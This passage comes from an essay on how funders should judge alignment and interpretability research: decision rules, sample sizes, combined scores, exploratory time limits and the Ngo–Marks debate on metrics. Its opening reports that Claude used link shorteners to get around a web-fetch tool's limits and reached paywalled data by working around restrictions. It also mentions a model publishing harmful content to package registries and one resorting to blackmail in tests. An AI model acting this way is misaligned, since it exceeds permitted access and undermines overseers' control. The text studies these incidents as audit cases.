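This alarm works only if someone finds the faults. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group that contained a fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million. Smaller faults are also useful, and there are more of them to compare. In October, Anthropic described cases where Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. For each case, the invented team could check whether its tool would have pointed an auditor towards the fault, ideally by running the tool on the model involved.

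Developers can also turn an incident into a permanent test. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 system card lists a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 did. Such a test will help catch a repeat. But once developers start choosing training methods partly by how well models do on the test, a good result will be weaker evidence of how the next model behaves in situations nobody has tested.

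## Deciding whether to continue, change or stop a line of research

Even with a sound measure, a funder still has to decide how to act on the result. The funder in the invented example must choose after twelve months whether to pay for a second year, when the team will have a year's work to defend. If nobody has agreed what would count as success, the team can present almost any set of results as promising.

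### Writing the rule before the work starts

The funder and the team can avoid much of this by settling four things at the start.

| To settle | The invented team's answer |
|---|---|
| Result that justifies continuing | An AI agent finds more planted faults with the tool than with chat alone |
| Smallest difference that counts | 10 percentage points |
| Date of review | Month 12 |
| Judge | An experienced auditor from another organisation, with no share in the grant |

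The smallest difference the team tries to detect should be one that would change what somebody does. Auditors told the team that they wouldn't learn new software for a gain of less than 10 percentage points. This threshold also determines how many runs the team needs. If the agent wins 35% of games with chat alone, the team needs about 380 runs with the tool and 380 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. It plans 400 of each, spread over 20 model organisms. The estimated gain will be less certain for models outside these 20.

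The rule also needs to cover unclear results. If the plausible range for the gain includes both 0 and 10 points, the funder should pay for more runs and postpone the decision about the second year.

After a review, a funder can change a project instead of simply renewing or closing it. Most public funders rarely intervene after making a grant. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, report that staff at ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, can abandon a project or cut or expand its budget or timeline. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, managers there can quickly end a project that fails to progress. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this model suits research with a definite mission on early-stage technologies. Much alignment work fits that description. But a manager with that much discretion can close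 a slow project too soon, so managers should have to explain in writing any departure from the agreed rule.

A project can also lose its value without failing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled the award. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway, judging by the last four or five leading AI models. The interviewee had thought that probably no team would win, but hadn't considered stopping so close to the deadline until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it.

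A rule based only on a team's own results would not have led to that decision. At its review, the invented team should therefore also ask whether someone else is about to produce the same tool, or whether the next generation of models will make it unnecessary.

### What a combined score hides

A funder with many grants may want to reduce each one to a single number. Suppose it weights the share of planted faults that a tool lists at 0.5, the agent's gain as a share of the 10-point target at 0.3, and use by a developer at 0.2.

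| | Invented team | Rival team |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults on the tool's list | 90% | 50% |
| Agent's gain over chat alone | 2 points | 9 points |
| Use by a developer | None | None |
| Combined score | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The two teams have almost equal scores but need to do different work. The invented team has to help auditors use what is already on the list, while the rival has to get more faults onto its list. The combined score also rewards the wrong work. The invented team could raise its combined score by 0.05 by putting every planted fault on the list, but the earlier calculation suggested that this would win only about one more game in a hundred.

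Multiplying the indicator scores instead of adding them would stop a strong result from making up for a weak one. But both teams would then score zero because no developer has used their tools, even if neither team expected that to happen this early.

An indicator that is an average can hide differences between the results it combines. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in ordinary language, beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 faults. A combined score can help a funder sort hundreds of applications, but a funder deciding about one project should look at the separate results.

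### The review at twelve months

Suppose the team brings these results to its review.

| Indicator | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault on the list | 18 of 20 model organisms | The tool picks up planted faults |
| Agent's wins | 148 of 400 with the tool, 140 of 400 with chat alone | A gain of 2 points, with a plausible range from −5 to +9 |
| Use by a developer | None | Little, because the schedule put adoption at month 26 |

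The range for the agent's gain excludes 10 points, so the tool has failed the agreed test. With only 50 runs of each kind, the range for the same 2-point gain would have been about −17 to +21, and the right decision would have been to run more games.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that current tools such as activation oracles do not clearly help AI agents investigate models, which is a common kind of failure.

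The doubt is now about one part of L1, the tool's success on model organisms. The fault usually appears on the list, but the agent mostly doesn't reach a correct finding from it.

The team estimates a 0.25 chance that a better presentation would fix this. If it does, L1 holds and the chance of averting harm is 0.024; otherwise it is 0.004. The overall forecast is therefore 0.25 × 0.024 + 0.75 × 0.004 = 0.009, down from 0.014 at the start.

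In the earlier example, the funder valued the cost of a second year the same as a 0.005 chance of averting the harm, so a forecast of 0.009 would still justify the whole year despite the failed test. But the funder can do slightly better by first paying two people to spend six weeks on the doubtful part, which costs a twentieth of the year's budget, or 0.00025. Three times in four the answer will be no, and the funder will save the cost of the year, worth 0.005, and give up a 0.004 chance of averting the harm. The average saving is 0.00075, three times the cost of the six weeks of work.

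The six weeks could compare three conditions with chat alone.

| What the agent receives | What a gain of 10 points would show |
|---|---|
| The list, which it has to open before it starts | The agent was neglecting the tool |
| The three most unusual concepts, each with passages where it was active | The agent needed a clearer presentation |
| The list with the correct concept marked | The list contains useful information, even if the agent can't pick it out |

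The last condition gives an upper limit on the agent's gain, because nobody could mark the correct concept in a real audit. If the agent gains almost nothing even in that condition, the team should stop. If it gains only in that condition, the team could try once more with a stronger agent or a few human auditors before deciding. A gain in either of the other conditions would justify a pilot on natural faults.

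There is some reason for hope, because three prompting techniques in AuditBench helped the agent only once a second model wrote the prompts.

A pilot on natural faults would be premature, even though L2 had the highest value of information at the start and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether gains on planted faults carry over to natural ones. The agent can't yet use a list that names the fault, so the pilot would probably fail whether or not the tool detects natural faults, and the team wouldn't know why. It is also too early to promote the tool to developers, but asking one developer's auditors what they would want to see on the screen would take little effort and could improve the six-week test.

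### Time limits for exploratory work

The hypothetical team knew from the start what its tool was for, but researchers following up something puzzling often can't name a target result in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team limits how long such work can continue without a target result.

The team recommends starting in a setting that looks useful for several reasons, such as deception by a released model or the way models reason through hard problems. It doesn't recommend starting with very small models or model organisms, because researchers can spend months on quirks that won't appear in leading systems. Projects on such models need a more convincing goal from the outset.

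Researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed period. Nanda's team uses two weeks, which he calls "aggressive" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and accepts that slow or expensive experiments need longer. Every few days, the researchers stop to ask what the main idea is. At the end of the period, they look for signs that the direction is working, ideally with someone outside the project.

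Researchers also look for a task that would show whether they have found something real. They may choose the task after the discovery, to suit it, but it can't depend only on interpretability's own concepts. Google DeepMind gives the example of an SAE feature that appears to represent evaluation awareness. The feature's apparent meaning is weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail. If researchers have no such task but want to continue, they extend the work once, for a fixed period.

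One project that the team supervised began by comparing a model trained to reason with its base model. The researchers noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They couldn't have set that test at the start because they hadn't yet noticed the pattern.

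Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Lindsey finds them less helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, researchers asked what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two without a definite goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak.

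A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended that project too early. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can use looser limits because it is among the first to examine new models, where there is a lot to find, and because it has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. A funder can check fairly easily whether a team is among the first to examine new models, but good judgement is harder to verify, and nearly every research team believes its own judgement is good.

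### Ngo and Marks on measuring progress

Richard Ngo objects to shared metrics because nobody can score new concepts on the old scale. He also thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning has pursued better scores instead of deep explanations of how AI systems think. In his view, making alignment research work the same way would steer people away from what it should contribute.

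Marks replied that people who claim an insight can support the claim by solving a problem nobody else can. His example is the atomic physicists of 1945, whose bomb released far more energy per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Researchers can choose the problem after they have the insight, though he thinks it is better to name it beforehand if possible. He accepted that a change in basic ideas could make the chosen problem irrelevant, but that objection applies to any concrete problem, whether or not it has a numerical score.

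Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to name beforehand the problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as inventing the theory. He would call work engineering if people already know which number they want to improve. He is happy for researchers to keep a list of unsolved problems, but doesn't want junior researchers to spend their time optimising a measure someone else designed. Good scientists, he argued, learn from how well their theories predict reality and can judge their own work without their colleagues' approval.

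Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics, and said that bad concrete problems are also worse than none. But he thought Ngo had described a field without settled ideas, and hadn't shown that getting better at telling which work is succeeding would be bad. He asked Ngo what was wrong with the measure Marks had proposed, the success rate of auditing agents. Ngo did not answer that question in his published replies.

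Ngo and Marks disagree more about how to guide an unfinished idea than about how to test a finished one. Ngo says that the objective measure of science is the ability to make powerful new predictions, which is close to Marks's test. But a funder who reviews work halfway through still has to choose between their views on how to guide it.

### Two cases from the history of science

The orbit of Mercury gives each of them some support. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the planet's closest point to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, a difference later measured at about 43 arcseconds a century. He had already explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by predicting another planet, Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846. He proposed an unseen planet near Mercury too, and people searched for it for decades without success.

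Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. In 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an early version, which gave only 18 arcseconds. The finished theory gave 43 in November 1915. Solving a problem he had named eight years earlier was excellent evidence that Einstein had understood something new, as Marks would expect.

But the same number would have been a poor guide in 1913. Asaph Hall had shown in 1894 that a tiny change to the exponent in Newton's law could account for Mercury's orbit. A funder who ranked theories by their error on that orbit alone would have preferred Hall's adjustment to Einstein's unfinished theory. The successful prediction of Neptune would also have encouraged the funder to keep paying for the search for another planet. This supports Ngo's point that people can know a problem is unsolved without knowing what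 kind of idea will solve it.

The case of saliency maps in machine learning counts against relying on researchers' own judgement. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer, and they often looked convincing, for example by picking out a bird's eye and beak. Marks describes in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* how Adebayo and colleagues (2018) got equally convincing maps from an untrained network. The maps were apparently detecting edges.

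Marks's own test can fail too. He and his colleagues used interpretability to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it identified people's professions, and their method beat the only reasonable alternative they could think of. He later learned that deleting gendered words from the training text worked about as well. A problem may therefore seem to be one that nobody else can solve only because nobody has tried the easy solution. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argues that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Researchers who want to validate an interpretability method should therefore test it on problems that are harder to detect that way.

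### How much work to exempt from early indicators

A funder who takes Ngo's argument seriously should support some work that has no early indicators to meet. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do such research, although its members disagree about how much. The team also suspects the field already does too much of it, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work.

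A fifth of the budget seems a reasonable starting point for a funder of alignment research, because so many of the field's indicators have done badly in tests, but there is no good evidence for any particular share. The share should be larger if the funder's own indicators fail such tests, and smaller if the funder expects dangerous systems within a few years and needs results before then.

A funder who supports only a few exploratory projects may wrongly conclude that exploration isn't worthwhile. If one project in ten succeeds, a funder with three projects will see no successes 73% of the time, compared with 12% for a funder with twenty. A small funder might do better to contribute to a larger programme than to run two or three projects alone.

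Researchers should have to claim the exemption for exploratory work before the work starts. Otherwise the team in the example, or any other team with a bad result, could call its work exploratory after the fact. The exemption should also have a fixed budget and end date. Until that date, a researcher from outside the project can ask the team a few questions every two or three months.

| Question | Sign of exploration | Sign of drift |
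|---|---|---|
| What have you changed your mind about? | A particular belief, and the result that changed it | Only how long the work will take |
| What have you given up on? | Several ideas, with reasons | Nothing |
| What do you expect that other people wouldn't? | A result that someone else could check | A claim that makes sense only in the team's own terms |

None of these questions requires a score to rise, and the last one uses the standard Ngo himself accepts. An articulate team can still give convincing answers without making progress, so the outside researcher should keep the answers and compare them with the next set. One vague answer means little, but a team that gives the same answers three times in a row has probably stopped exploring. Einstein could have passed this check well before he correctly explained Mercury's orbit. In 1911 he published a prediction that the sun's gravity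 bends starlight, which astronomers could test during an eclipse, although his figure was only half the one he reached in 1915.
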